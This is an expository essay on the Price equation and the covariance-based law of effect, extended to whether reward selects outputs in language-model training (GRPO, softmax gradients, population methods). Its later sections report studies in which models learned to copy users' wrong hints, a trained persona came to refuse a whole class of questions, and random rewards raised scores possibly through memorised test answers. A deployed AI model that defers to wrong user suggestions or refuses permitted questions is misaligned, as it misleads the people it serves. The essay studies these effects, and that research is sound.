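w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if dark mice have more pups than pale ones. The other term describes transmission, and it is negative if pups tend to be paler than their parents. The equation follows from definitions and algebra alone, without any assumption about genes or hawks.

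Suppose an animal presses lever A on 20 per cent of occasions and lever B on the rest, and the success weight w is 2 for A and 1 for B. Let z be 1 for a press on A and 0 for a press on B. The mean weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the average of wz is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. If nothing changes in transmission, the share of A rises by 0.16/1.2, from 20 per cent to one third. If one in ten of the presses that should have gone to A goes to B instead, the transmission term is −0.04, and the share of A rises to 30 per cent.

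The weights are hard to determine because nobody can count the offspring of a press. Weights of 2 for A and 1 for B exactly fit a rise in A's share from 20 per cent to one third. Equal weights fit it too if a change in transmission turns one B press in six into an A press, since both the rise and 0.8/6 are about 0.133. The Price equation holds for both descriptions, although selection accounts for the whole change in the first and none of it in the second.

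### Food in place of fitness

Baum proposed in 2017 that the population is made up of behaviours, with one set of trials as the parents and a later set as the offspring. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, objects that Baum does not fully explain how the parent behaviours produce the offspring behaviours, so it is hard to say what a behaviour's fitness is. For this reason, Borgstede and F. Eggert had already made the animal the unit of selection in 2021, since animals, unlike behaviours, live and die.

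Their derivation starts with a population of, say, pigeons that differ in how much they peck. Over a period too short for breeding, each surviving bird counts as its own offspring. Fitness is then simply survival, and the transmission term contains whatever changes the birds have made in their own behaviour. Borgstede and Eggert next divide each bird's time into episodes of the same kind, such as sessions in the same box, and apply the Price equation again within the transmission term. For a single bird, with b as the amount of pecking in an episode, this gives

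wΔb = Cov(w, b) + E(wΔb),

where the left side describes the whole bird and the averages on the right run over its episodes.

But a bird cannot survive one session more than another, so its fitness does not vary between episodes and the covariance would be zero. Borgstede and Eggert therefore assume that the animal adjusts its behaviour to something that predicts fitness, such as food. Let p be the amount of food in an episode, and let β be the slope that relates food to fitness across the population, which means roughly how much each extra unit of food improves a bird's chances. Apart from a weighting by the bird's own fitness, the result is the covariance-based law of effect:

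change in behaviour = β Cov(p, b) + δ.

The remainder, δ, contains every change that is not selection.

For example, suppose a pigeon pecks 10, 20 and 30 times a minute in three sessions and gets 1, 2 and 3 grains a minute. The average product of the two rates is 140/3 and the product of their averages is 40, so the covariance is about 6.7. If the bird had received 2 grains a minute in every session, it would have eaten the same amount, but the covariance would have been zero and, under the law, none of the change would have been due to selection. The law is thus about contingency over a stretch of time, whether or not a grain arrived immediately after a peck.

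Replacing fitness with food adds a biological assumption, that natural selection has made pigeons peck more when their pecking has gone with food. This does not follow from Price's algebra. The assumption is plausible, but the pigeons in Williams and Williams's experiment kept pecking although each peck cancelled their food. The covariance between their pecking and food was negative, so the law's selection term was negative too. The law is still consistent with their behaviour, and rules out very little in general, because δ includes whatever kept them pecking.

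The law does give a better definition of a reinforcer than Skinner's. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, agrees with Meehl that the law of effect becomes a tautology when people identify reinforcers only after seeing what they did to behaviour. In Borgstede's model, the value of spending more time on an activity is how much doing so is expected to raise evolutionary fitness, whether or not the animal then does it more. Borgstede means fitness in the conditions in which the species evolved, so Thorndike's example of drunkenness is not a counterexample. But relying on those conditions also makes β very hard to measure.

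*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* goes further and concludes that the law makes the words "strength" and "reinforcer" superfluous. On this account, a rat presses a lever more because pressing covaries with a predictor of fitness, and there is no further quantity for the food to strengthen. This avoids the dispute over how to measure strength, but leaves open what happens in the rat between sessions, which "strength" was meant to describe, however vaguely.

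### What the law predicts

Blocking is the main example in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*. When Kamin's rats had already learned that a noise signalled shock, an added light gave no further information about when shocks would come. The light explained no additional variance, so the law predicts no change in behaviour towards it. The older Rescorla–Wagner model explains the same result by a limit on associative strength. Each pairing adds less strength as the signals' combined strength approaches the limit, and the noise alone has already nearly reached it.

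The explanation by variance works for these rats because they had met the noise without the light. It gives no definite answer for rats that had met the two only together. Crediting all the predictive power to the noise, all to the light, or half to each would fit the record equally well. Reynolds's pigeons had also met red and the triangle only together. So the law does not solve the problem of coextensive properties, and its supporters would need another principle to predict what those animals learned.

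The two explanations of blocking should predict different results if an experimenter reverses the order, giving the combined trials first and the noise alone afterwards. The variance that each signal explains over the rat's whole history is the same in either order, so on that measure the light should again count for little. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the light gains strength in the combined trials and does not lose it in the later trials with noise alone. The experiment would be a good test, provided that defenders of the law said beforehand how much of the animal's history to include.

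The law also differs from the view that food strengthens whatever it follows. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons that had obtained food in one place had to change to another to get more. The birds changed places more often, whereas simple strengthening would have kept them where they had just been fed. The law predicts this increase because switching covaried with food. But the article acknowledges that someone who believes in strengthening can make the same prediction by treating switching as an operant in its own right.

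In another study, Simon and Baum had people talk with two of the experimenters' assistants, who expressed approval at different rates. Half of the approval came while the speaker was looking at the assistant and half came regardless. The difference in timing did not affect how people divided their talk, which is evidence against the idea that reward strengthens the behaviour it closely follows. A third set of results is harder to explain. Children walked faster to a playmat when its colour signalled a long video there, and more slowly when they had just watched a long one. If long videos strengthened walking, the children should have walked faster afterwards. But the length of the video did not depend on how fast they walked, so a covariance between the two does not obviously explain their speed either.

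More specific predictions require extra assumptions about the situation. Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, built a model of choice that explains how changeover delays affect matching, Herrnstein's rule of proportion. A changeover delay is a short period after an animal switches options during which the new option cannot deliver a reward. The explanation depends on the model's assumptions as well as the law, so a different model could use the same law and fail.

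### Estimating selection in nine pigeons

In *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection*, Borgstede and Anselme (2024) made the first attempt to use this theory to measure selection in an experiment. Nine pigeons searched a board with 60 covered holes. The 30 holes on one side each held a grain or a pea, and the others were empty. A coloured sign marked each side. Between the first and fourth days, the birds' average rate of finding food doubled. They pecked more accurately, getting food with 13 per cent of their pecks instead of 7, but their average share of time on the side with the food fell slightly, from 80 to 76 per cent.

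To estimate how much selection had changed each part of the behaviour, Borgstede and Anselme wrote the rate of finding food, C, as a product:

C = A × V × S,

where A is the share of time on the food side, V the rate of pecking there and S the food obtained per peck. They then asked what A would have been on the fourth day if the bird had pecked as it did that day but had found food only at the first day's rate. The difference between the actual A and this hypothetical one is their estimate of selection on A:

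(C₂ − C₁)/(V₂S₂).

They did the same for V and S. All three estimates were positive for all nine birds. Borgstede and Anselme conclude that selection was effective even where the raw data did not show it.

This conclusion does not follow, because the sign of the estimate depends only on whether the bird found food faster on the fourth day. All nine did, so all 27 estimates had to be positive. One pigeon's share of time on the food side fell from 89 to 48 per cent, yet the estimated effect of selection was still an increase of 12 percentage points. The estimate can be large even for a bird whose behaviour has not changed. Suppose a pigeon spends 80 per cent of its time on the food side on both days and pecks in the same way, but the experimenter widens the slits over the holes so that twice as many pecks succeed. C and S both double, so the estimated effect of selection is an increase of 40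 percentage points, with a remainder of −40.

Borgstede and Anselme warn against adding the three estimates together, since each assumes that the other two parts of the behaviour stay the same. They also say that experiments cannot test the law itself, because it follows from a mathematical identity. They compare it to Newton's F = ma, which predicts nothing until someone specifies the forces. But physicists can find the force of a spring by hanging weights from it and then predict how the spring will move something else. The pigeon study calculates selection from the change in feeding that selection is supposed to explain, and does not use the result to predict anything.

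### Selection without offspring

Tonneau's objection that responses leave no offspring applies to Baum's version of the Price equation. Borgstede and Eggert avoid it by treating the animals as the units, but this makes each animal its own offspring. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* instead uses degrees of relatedness between measurements, and defines the fitness of an earlier measurement as its average relatedness to the later ones.

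Reinforcement sets these degrees of relatedness for the pigeon that pecked 10, 20 and 30 times a minute in three sessions and earned 1, 2 and 3 grains. If older sessions count as much as recent ones, the sessions have fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which average 1. The covariance between fitness and pecking is 3.3, so selection should raise the average from 20 pecks a minute to 23.3. If the bird pecks 26 times a minute in the next session, the remainder is 2.7. If it pecks 15 times, the remainder is −8.3. The equation holds in both cases. Adding that the remainder will be small would turn it into a claim about pigeons, which the result of 15 pecks a minute would refute.

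This version answers Tonneau by dropping the requirement he said was unmet. The article accepts that selection then also occurs in lifeless things. When a liquid evaporates, the faster particles are more likely to escape, so the average energy of those left behind falls and the liquid cools. The article calls this a genuine selection process. That conflicts with Skinner's view, which confined selection to living things and machines made by them. Calling reinforcement selection is also not much help if the term covers a cooling liquid too. The article says that the equation shows whether selection occurs but not how.

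Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the same mathematics to the procedures by which computers learn. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, writes the change in a set of parameters θ as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually the slope of performance as the parameters change, and the metric M rescales the step in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank shows that natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the common methods for training neural networks have this form.

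The lever example shows where the first term comes from. The weight rises by 1 when z goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The variance of z is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and slope times variance gives the covariance of 0.16. In a population, M is the variance, and selection stops when every member is alike. But a programmer can also apply the formula to a single number. If performance is −(θ − 3)² and θ is 1, the slope is 4, and setting M to 0.1 moves θ to 1.4. There is only one θ, so there are no members that vary or leave more offspring than others. Frank states that the law is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that results about slopes and step sizes can carry over from one field to another, but not that the processes in those fields have the same causes.

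### Whether an identity can explain

Critics have made a similar complaint about the Price equation in biology. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, reports that Nowak and Highfield dismissed it as a tautology, while Frank considers its generality a strength. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to changes in songs, explains that the complaint arises because both sides of the equation consist of quantities already measured, and the covariance may be different in the next generation. In the lever example, the share of A will rise from one third to one half in the next round if the weights are still 2 and 1, but the equation cannot be used to predict whether they will be.

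The Price equation is an identity, but it can still be part of an explanation if the causal information comes from outside the algebra. *Price's equation made clear* says that every kind of selection can be represented as a covariance, but that not every covariance can be interpreted as selection. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* starts with explicit causal models, then uses the equation to work out how each path contributes to evolutionary change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes work by Otsuka and Okasha that interprets the equation's terms by what would happen if someone intervened to set one quantity.

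Even when the causes of a population's change are correctly identified, philosophers disagree about whether selection is one of them. In 2002 Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued that natural selection is a mathematical summary of many individual births and deaths. One mouse is eaten by a hawk, another freezes and a third raises six pups, and each event has its own causes. On their view, such events together fully account for a mouse population becoming darker, and selection is not an additional cause.

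Denis Walsh, who holds a similar view, has argued that the apparent effects of selection can depend on how one divides up a population, which should not be true of a real cause. This is a serious problem for the covariance-based law. Suppose a pigeon pecks 10 and 20 times a minute in two morning sessions and gets 2 grains and 1 grain of food a minute. In two evening sessions it pecks 30 and 40 times a minute and gets 4 and 3 grains. The covariance between pecking and food is −2.5 within the mornings and within the evenings, but +7.5 over all four sessions. Under the law, selection therefore favours pecking if mornings and evenings count as episodes of the same kind, and opposes it if they don't.

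Borgstede would reply that episodes belong together only if they share the same contingencies. That rule is sensible, but the bird may not group episodes that way. If it cannot tell mornings from evenings, its pecking may increase even though more pecking brought less food at each time of day. Covariance alone therefore does not explain the change in pecking, because we have to find out what the bird distinguishes before we know which covariance matters.

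On the other side, Sober and Roberta Millstein hold that selection is a population-level cause. The best argument for this is that we can intervene on it. If we move the mice to pale rock, the relation between colour and survival reverses, and in time so does the trend in colour. Selection can be a cause even though it consists of individual deaths, just as raising the temperature of a gas makes a balloon expand even though temperature is an average over molecules. In reinforcement, an experimenter can likewise intervene by changing the relation between pressing and food, and see whether pressing changes.

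The two sides disagree less about reinforcement than they seem to. In evolution, hawks do not make the surviving mice any darker, so the average changes only because of which mice are left. But a pigeon's sessions all belong to one bird, and the grain changes that bird. Someone who thinks selection is only a summary can therefore accept Dennett's claim that this pigeon pecks because grain followed its pecks, since that claim is about individual events. The two sides still disagree about whether the covariance has an effect beyond that of each separate pairing of a peck with grain.

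Disconnecting the feeder removes the pairings and the covariance together, so it would not settle this. A better experiment would change the covariance in two different ways. Suppose a rat presses a lever in half of all seconds. If a second with a press brings a pellet with probability 0.2 and a second without a press never does, the covariance is 0.05. For one group of rats, the experimenter reduces the probability after a press to 0.1. For another group, the experimenter leaves that probability at 0.2 but delivers a free pellet with probability 0.1 in seconds without a press. Either change halves the covariance to 0.025, but the first halves the total amount of food and the second increases it by half.

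If only pairings mattered, pressing should fall in the first group and stay up in the second. If pressing fell by about the same amount in both, the covariance would be the simplest explanation. The experimenter would also have to show that the second group wasn't pressing less just because it was full, for instance by giving other rats the same amount of extra food outside the sessions. Even this result would not show how a rat keeps track of the covariance. Gallistel, in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, distinguishes two possibilities. Consequences may gradually change how an animal responds, by trial and error, in which case it must adjust slowly to sudden changes in conditions. Or the animal may respond in a fixed way to information about its surroundings, in which case it can adjust as abruptly as they change. In the second case, the rat's presses would still covary with food and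 would still change when the covariance did, but the rat would be using the food as information, and no behaviour would have been selected.

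## Whether reward selects in reinforcement learning algorithms

Psychologists have to infer from a rat's behaviour how food changes the animal. Engineers have less to infer about a machine, because they write its learning procedure and can inspect each step. We can therefore ask whether reward selects a machine's outputs without first finding out how a brain works.

### One update of a language model

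A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. A policy gradient changes the parameters so that outputs with above-average reward become more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps.

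Suppose the question is "7 × 8". The program first samples a group of answers from the model, say eight. A grader gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is 56 and 0 otherwise. If three answers are right, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves 0.625 for each right answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. GRPO divides these figures by the standard deviation of the eight rewards to get the answers' advantages, which are 1.29 and −0.77. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of each answer. It adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of answers with positive advantages and lower that of the others, then discards the eight answers.

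Because of the subtraction, a right answer has a large effect on training in a group of mostly wrong answers and no effect in a group where every answer is right. Success is relative in natural selection too, since dark mice become more common only if they leave more pups than the average mouse.

One way to test whether food had selected a pigeon's activity was to give a second pigeon food after a different activity. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, did something very similar with a small language model. They first trained it to respond in one of two ways to multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. About half the time it began with "I am Alice", then answered A questions but refused B questions. Otherwise it began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. They then rewarded only correct answers to A questions,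 and the model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. When they started again from the same two-way model and rewarded correct answers to B questions instead, it came to answer as Bob.

Reward can select outputs in Dennett's causal sense. The evidence is clearer than it is for pecking, because food itself makes pigeons peck, while nothing about the reward makes a model call itself Alice. Whether this is also selection in the biologist's sense depends on how the outputs' probabilities change and whether anything reproduces.

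### Why rare behaviour fares differently

Biologists and game theorists often describe selection with the replicator equation. Let π(a) be the share of a population that uses strategy a, u(a) the payoff of that strategy, and ū the average payoff in the population. Then

rate of change of π(a) = π(a)[u(a) − ū].

A strategy with an above-average payoff spreads. Dividing both sides by π(a) gives the growth per member, u(a) − ū, which doesn't depend directly on how common the strategy is.

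One simple learning rule, Cross's rule, leads to this equation exactly on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the rule for an agent that has just taken action a and received a payoff u between 0 and 1. With a step size α, the agent changes the probability of a to

π(a) + αu(1 − π(a)),

and the probability of every other action b to

π(b) − αuπ(b).

To find the average effect on a, we add up what happens after each possible action. With probability π(a) the agent takes a, whose probability then rises by αu(a)(1 − π(a)). With probability π(b) it takes some other action b, and the probability of a falls by αu(b)π(a). The average change is therefore

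απ(a)[u(a)(1 − π(a)) − Σπ(b)u(b)],

where the sum covers the other actions. Since π(a)u(a) and that sum together make up ū, this equals απ(a)[u(a) − ū].

For example, let action A have probability 0.2 and payoff 1, let B have payoff 0, and let α be 0.1. The agent takes A one time in five, and A's probability then rises to 0.28. Otherwise it stays at 0.2. The average new probability is 0.216, an increase of 0.016, which matches the formula's 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that the link holds for whole histories of learning as well as single steps. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives a form of their result for two-player games, in which the path of learning approaches the path of the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero.

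Policy gradients usually work differently. The model gives each option a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Training changes the logits. For a single choice, the average change in the logit of option a is the step size times

π(a)[r(a) − r̄],

where r(a) is the option's reward and r̄ the average reward. This looks just like the replicator equation, but it gives the change in the logit and not the change in the probability. A small change in a logit alters a small probability roughly in proportion to that probability. The factor π(a) therefore enters twice.

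Suppose A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, with a step size of 1 on each of the two logits. If A starts with probability 0.20, its logit rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and B's falls by the same amount. This multiplies the odds of A against B by e^0.32, or about 1.38, and A's probability rises to about 0.256. If A starts at 0.01, each logit moves by only 0.0099, and A's probability rises to about 0.0102.

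In the earlier Price equation example, presses on lever A had a success weight of 2 and presses on B a weight of 1. Those weights double the odds of A in each round, wherever it starts, so A goes from 0.20 to 0.333 or from 0.01 to 0.0198. At that rate A takes seven rounds to get from 0.01 to more than a half, compared with more than 50 under the softmax gradient. The gradient could match the weights' effect in a single round with a larger step size, but the step size would have to be about 2.2 when A starts at 0.20 and 35 when it starts at 0.01.

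The reason is that a lone dark mouse has its pups whether or not there are other dark mice, while a training procedure gets evidence that A is good only when it samples A. Cross's rule also raises A's probability only after A occurs, but it then adds almost the whole step to that probability. With a step size of 0.1, a single rewarded A raises A's probability from 0.01 to 0.109. The softmax gradient adds its step to A's logit, which multiplies a small probability by a modest factor, so the same event raises A's probability to about 0.012.

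Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed how this can hurt a learner when conditions change. In their game, a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as an opponent, who shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player can also forfeit a round, which counts as a loss. By the switch, the softmax gradient had made tails so improbable that the player adapted slowly. The gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while that of Hedge, an algorithm whose continuous version is the replicator equation, stayed constant. Hennes and colleagues then removed the extra factor from the gradient with a one-line change.

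The softmax gradient can also make one behaviour more common relative to another that earns the same reward. Suppose two answers both earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and everything else earns nothing. The replicator equation keeps the first answer three times as common as the second. A softmax step of size 1 raises the first logit by 0.18 and the second by 0.06, so the ratio rises from 3 to about 3.4. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this happens whenever several options share the highest reward and one starts out more probable, so one answer can crowd out another that is equally good.

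*Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes the opposite view of GRPO, describing it as "pure selection" with a drift like that of the replicator equation when the grader makes no errors. It gets this result by using an effective fitness that already includes the correction for softmax, so an answer's fitness depends on how common the answer is, even if its reward does not. Biologists recognise frequency-dependent fitness, so the description is legitimate, but it makes the difference in what happens to rare behaviour harder to see.

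Other versions of the algorithm need no such adjustment. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the probabilities, gives the replicator equation exactly. Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised update that multiplies each probability by e raised to the step size times the advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If A's advantage exceeds B's by 1 and the step size is 0.69, the odds of A over B double, as they did with weights of 2 and 1.

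None of this shows that outputs reproduce, since a single agent with one set of probabilities can follow Cross's rule. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, makes a similar point about institutions. A replicator-type equation can track how the shares of different types change through reform, imitation or even reclassification, so anyone who uses it has to say which event moves a share from one type to another.

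### One set of parameters

In GRPO, the event is a change in the parameters. Some of Lewontin's conditions for selection hold for the sampled outputs: the outputs have to vary, and their success has to vary with them. If all eight answers sampled for "7 × 8" are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. If the eight answers are identical, they have no effect even when a faulty grader gives them different rewards, because their advantages add up to zero and the resulting changes cancel out.

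Reproduction is missing. The altered parameters produce the next 56, which isn't copied from any earlier answer. The parameters don't reproduce either, since an update doesn't change how many there are, and the same is true of the connections in Tonneau and Sokolowski's example.

One could reply that an output's probability measures how many copies it will have. If output A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.256, each A has in effect 1.28 descendants. But this count also gives descendants to outputs that the procedure never sampled. When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded answers to A questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although this stage of training included no B questions and the two sets differed only in their label. It is as if hawks on one island had changed the colour of the mice on another.

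The effect on B questions is easy to understand as a change in a single model. Training made the model more likely to answer as Alice, and Alice refuses B questions. The effect is much harder to explain by some answers succeeding more than others, because no answer to a B question had succeeded or failed.

### Training with populations

Some training methods do use populations. In evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of a model, changes the parameters of each copy slightly at random, and scores them all. In the earlier example, where the single parameter θ is 1 and performance is −(θ − 3)², copies at 0.9 and 1.1 score −4.41 and −3.61. Dividing the difference of 0.8 by the distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 4, the same as direct calculation, so the program again moves θ to 1.4.

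The two copies differ, and so do their scores, but neither becomes the next model, which lies outside their range. This version of evolution strategies uses a temporary population to estimate a gradient. Other versions do meet the conditions for selection, because they keep the best copies and make new, slightly altered copies from them.

Population-based training meets the conditions for selection more clearly. Several models train side by side, each with its own settings, such as the step size. From time to time the program overwrites a poorly performing model with a copy of a better one and slightly alters the copied settings. The models vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit their parameters and most of their settings. Between rounds of copying, each model also learns by ordinary gradient steps, and its copies inherit what it has learned. This inheritance is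 Lamarckian, but as with Killeen's bacteria, it doesn't prevent selection among the models.

The copying does not need a central program. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, analyse a swarm of simple robots, each with a few numbers that govern how it moves and a memory from which it calculates its own reward. When two robots exchange information, one copies the other's numbers and memory. If the robots have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that the second copies the first is

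½(1 + tanh[α(R₁ − R₂)]),

where α sets how much the difference in reward matters. With α at 1 and a difference of 1, the robot with the higher reward is the one copied 88 per cent of the time. Small random changes keep the numbers varied, and Jung and colleagues find that this variety is essential if the swarm is to adapt. They connect their equations with the replicator equation and with the Moran model, a standard model of a population of fixed size. Here no robot is born or dies, but the sets of numbers have parents and offspring, so they can undergo selection.

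Results about such populations need not hold for a single learner, even though the equations share a form. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, observe that natural selection and reinforcement learning can both follow replicator equations, but that natural selection changes the frequencies of strategies in a population while reinforcement learning changes an individual. Even if cooperation spreads by reproduction or imitation, individuals may be unable to learn it from their own experience. They therefore derived separate conditions for learners. In one game, two players meet repeatedly, and cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. One strategy is to cooperate after both players made the same choice and defect after they made different ones. Learners can sustain this strategy if they value a reward one round later at more than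 c/(b − c) times an immediate reward. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one half.

### Traits that accompany rewarded outputs

The weights in the Price equation were hard to determine for animals because nobody could count the offspring of a lever press, but one can calculate them for a language model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines the weight of an output as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If A and B are the only possible outputs and A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.256, A's weight is 1.28 and B's is 0.93. The weights average 1 under the probabilities before the update, so the change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between weight and trait, plus a term for change in transmission. Updating the model does not change whether a given text agrees with a hint, so the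 transmission term is zero for traits of this kind.

Soubki and colleagues use the equation to track hitchhiker traits, which they define as those that become more or less common during training although the reward function does not explicitly target them. In their main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each question came with a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the user had suggested. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers to each.

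They tested the model on 512 other questions, showing each one twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They recorded how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. The result is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, the result was close to 0.

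In every condition, the change that Soubki and colleagues calculated from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. The equation is an identity, so the two figures had to agree apart from sampling error. The close fit shows that about a thousand answers per update for each version of the hint are enough to estimate the covariance, but it does not confirm a hypothesis about why the model came to follow hints. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes between saved versions of a model and does not forecast them. The calculation needs the model's probabilities after the update, so nobody can do it beforehand.

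They repeated the exercise with features, which here are patterns of activity that a separate program had extracted from inside a somewhat larger model. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so that the same text would always produce the same activity. In the first few updates, features that had initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. This is more informative than the fit, because a feature's correlation before training predicted whether it would become more or less active, though not by how much.

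Following hints was probably not a hitchhiker in the genetic sense, meaning a useless gene that spreads because it lies close to a useful one. If half the hints are right, a model that copies them is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it guesses among four options. Copying therefore increases the reward for a model that can't do the sums, and this one had to reply in at most 16 tokens (pieces of text), which left little room for working. When hints were right 25 per cent of the time, copying them was no better than guessing, and the model did not develop the habit.

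In Sober's terms, there was probably selection for following hints, at least in the conditions where the hints were better than the model's own arithmetic. The grader checked only whether each answer was correct, but the test measured a way of responding, and a way of responding can earn reward through something the grader never checks. Similarly, a frog's habit of snapping at small black things fed its ancestors because the things were flies, and we would not call the habit a passenger, carried along by selection for some other trait.

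The same problem affects the example Soubki and colleagues use to introduce the idea. They treat the tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, which is about half a metre long, as a trait that accompanies success without causing it. But they also report a 1982 experiment by Malte Andersson in which males with artificially lengthened tails had more success in mating, so the long tail is a cause of that success. Their later example of Dmitry Belyaev's foxes fits better. Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

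Training can produce clear hitchhikers, which are traits that spread without earning reward themselves. Soubki and colleagues built a simulation in which a hidden quality determined how often each action earned reward, and a separate trait was more common among high-quality actions. The trait became more common with training although it had no effect on reward. Similarly, in the Alice and Bob experiment, refusing B questions earned no reward while the model trained on A questions, but the refusals became universal because they belonged to the same persona as the correct answers.

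Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. If the trait only accompanies the behaviour that earns reward, a model can lose it and still earn as much as before. But if the trait is how the model earns its reward, as with useful hints, the penalty works against the reward for correct answers, and developers may have to change the training questions as well.

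### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improved even when their rewards were random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

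Under GRPO, random rewards don't by themselves favour any answer, because the advantage for any given answer averages zero. Most of the answers that happened to be rewarded were correct, but so were most of the others, and GRPO makes the unrewarded answers less likely. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards helped.

Training with random rewards made the model write code more often. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers included Python code, although it could not run it. After training, as many as 95.6 per cent did. Before training, about 61 per cent of the answers with code were right, against 28 per cent of the others. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer by stating that it would use Python, which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.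 So writing more code does improve the Qwen model's results, and a good part of the gain from training probably came from making an existing habit more frequent.

This doesn't explain why random rewards made the habit more frequent. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of outputs can change the model. Once a piece of text has become more probable by a set fraction, say 20 per cent, GRPO stops raising its probability. A piece with probability 0.6 can gain 0.12, while a piece with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When they removed it, random rewards no longer produced a consistent rise over 650 updates, though individual runs improved or deteriorated by chance. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore presents clipping bias as the explanation.

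Chen and colleagues dispute this. They calculate that the bias is too small to be a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue that clipping makes a model's outputs more uniform but does not in itself make them more accurate. Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already good, because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce. This seems to explain why random rewards do little harm to strong models better than it explains why those models improve.

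Another possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that the model, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, against 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. On a 2025 mathematics examination written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

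Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more specialised material. They then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

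In the first comparison, one run raised the later version from 13.5 per cent to 80 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The second comparison is better evidence, because no single run could have produced an average gain of 13.7 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless strings. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem, random rewards raised one model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its accuracy never went above 23 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of such gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

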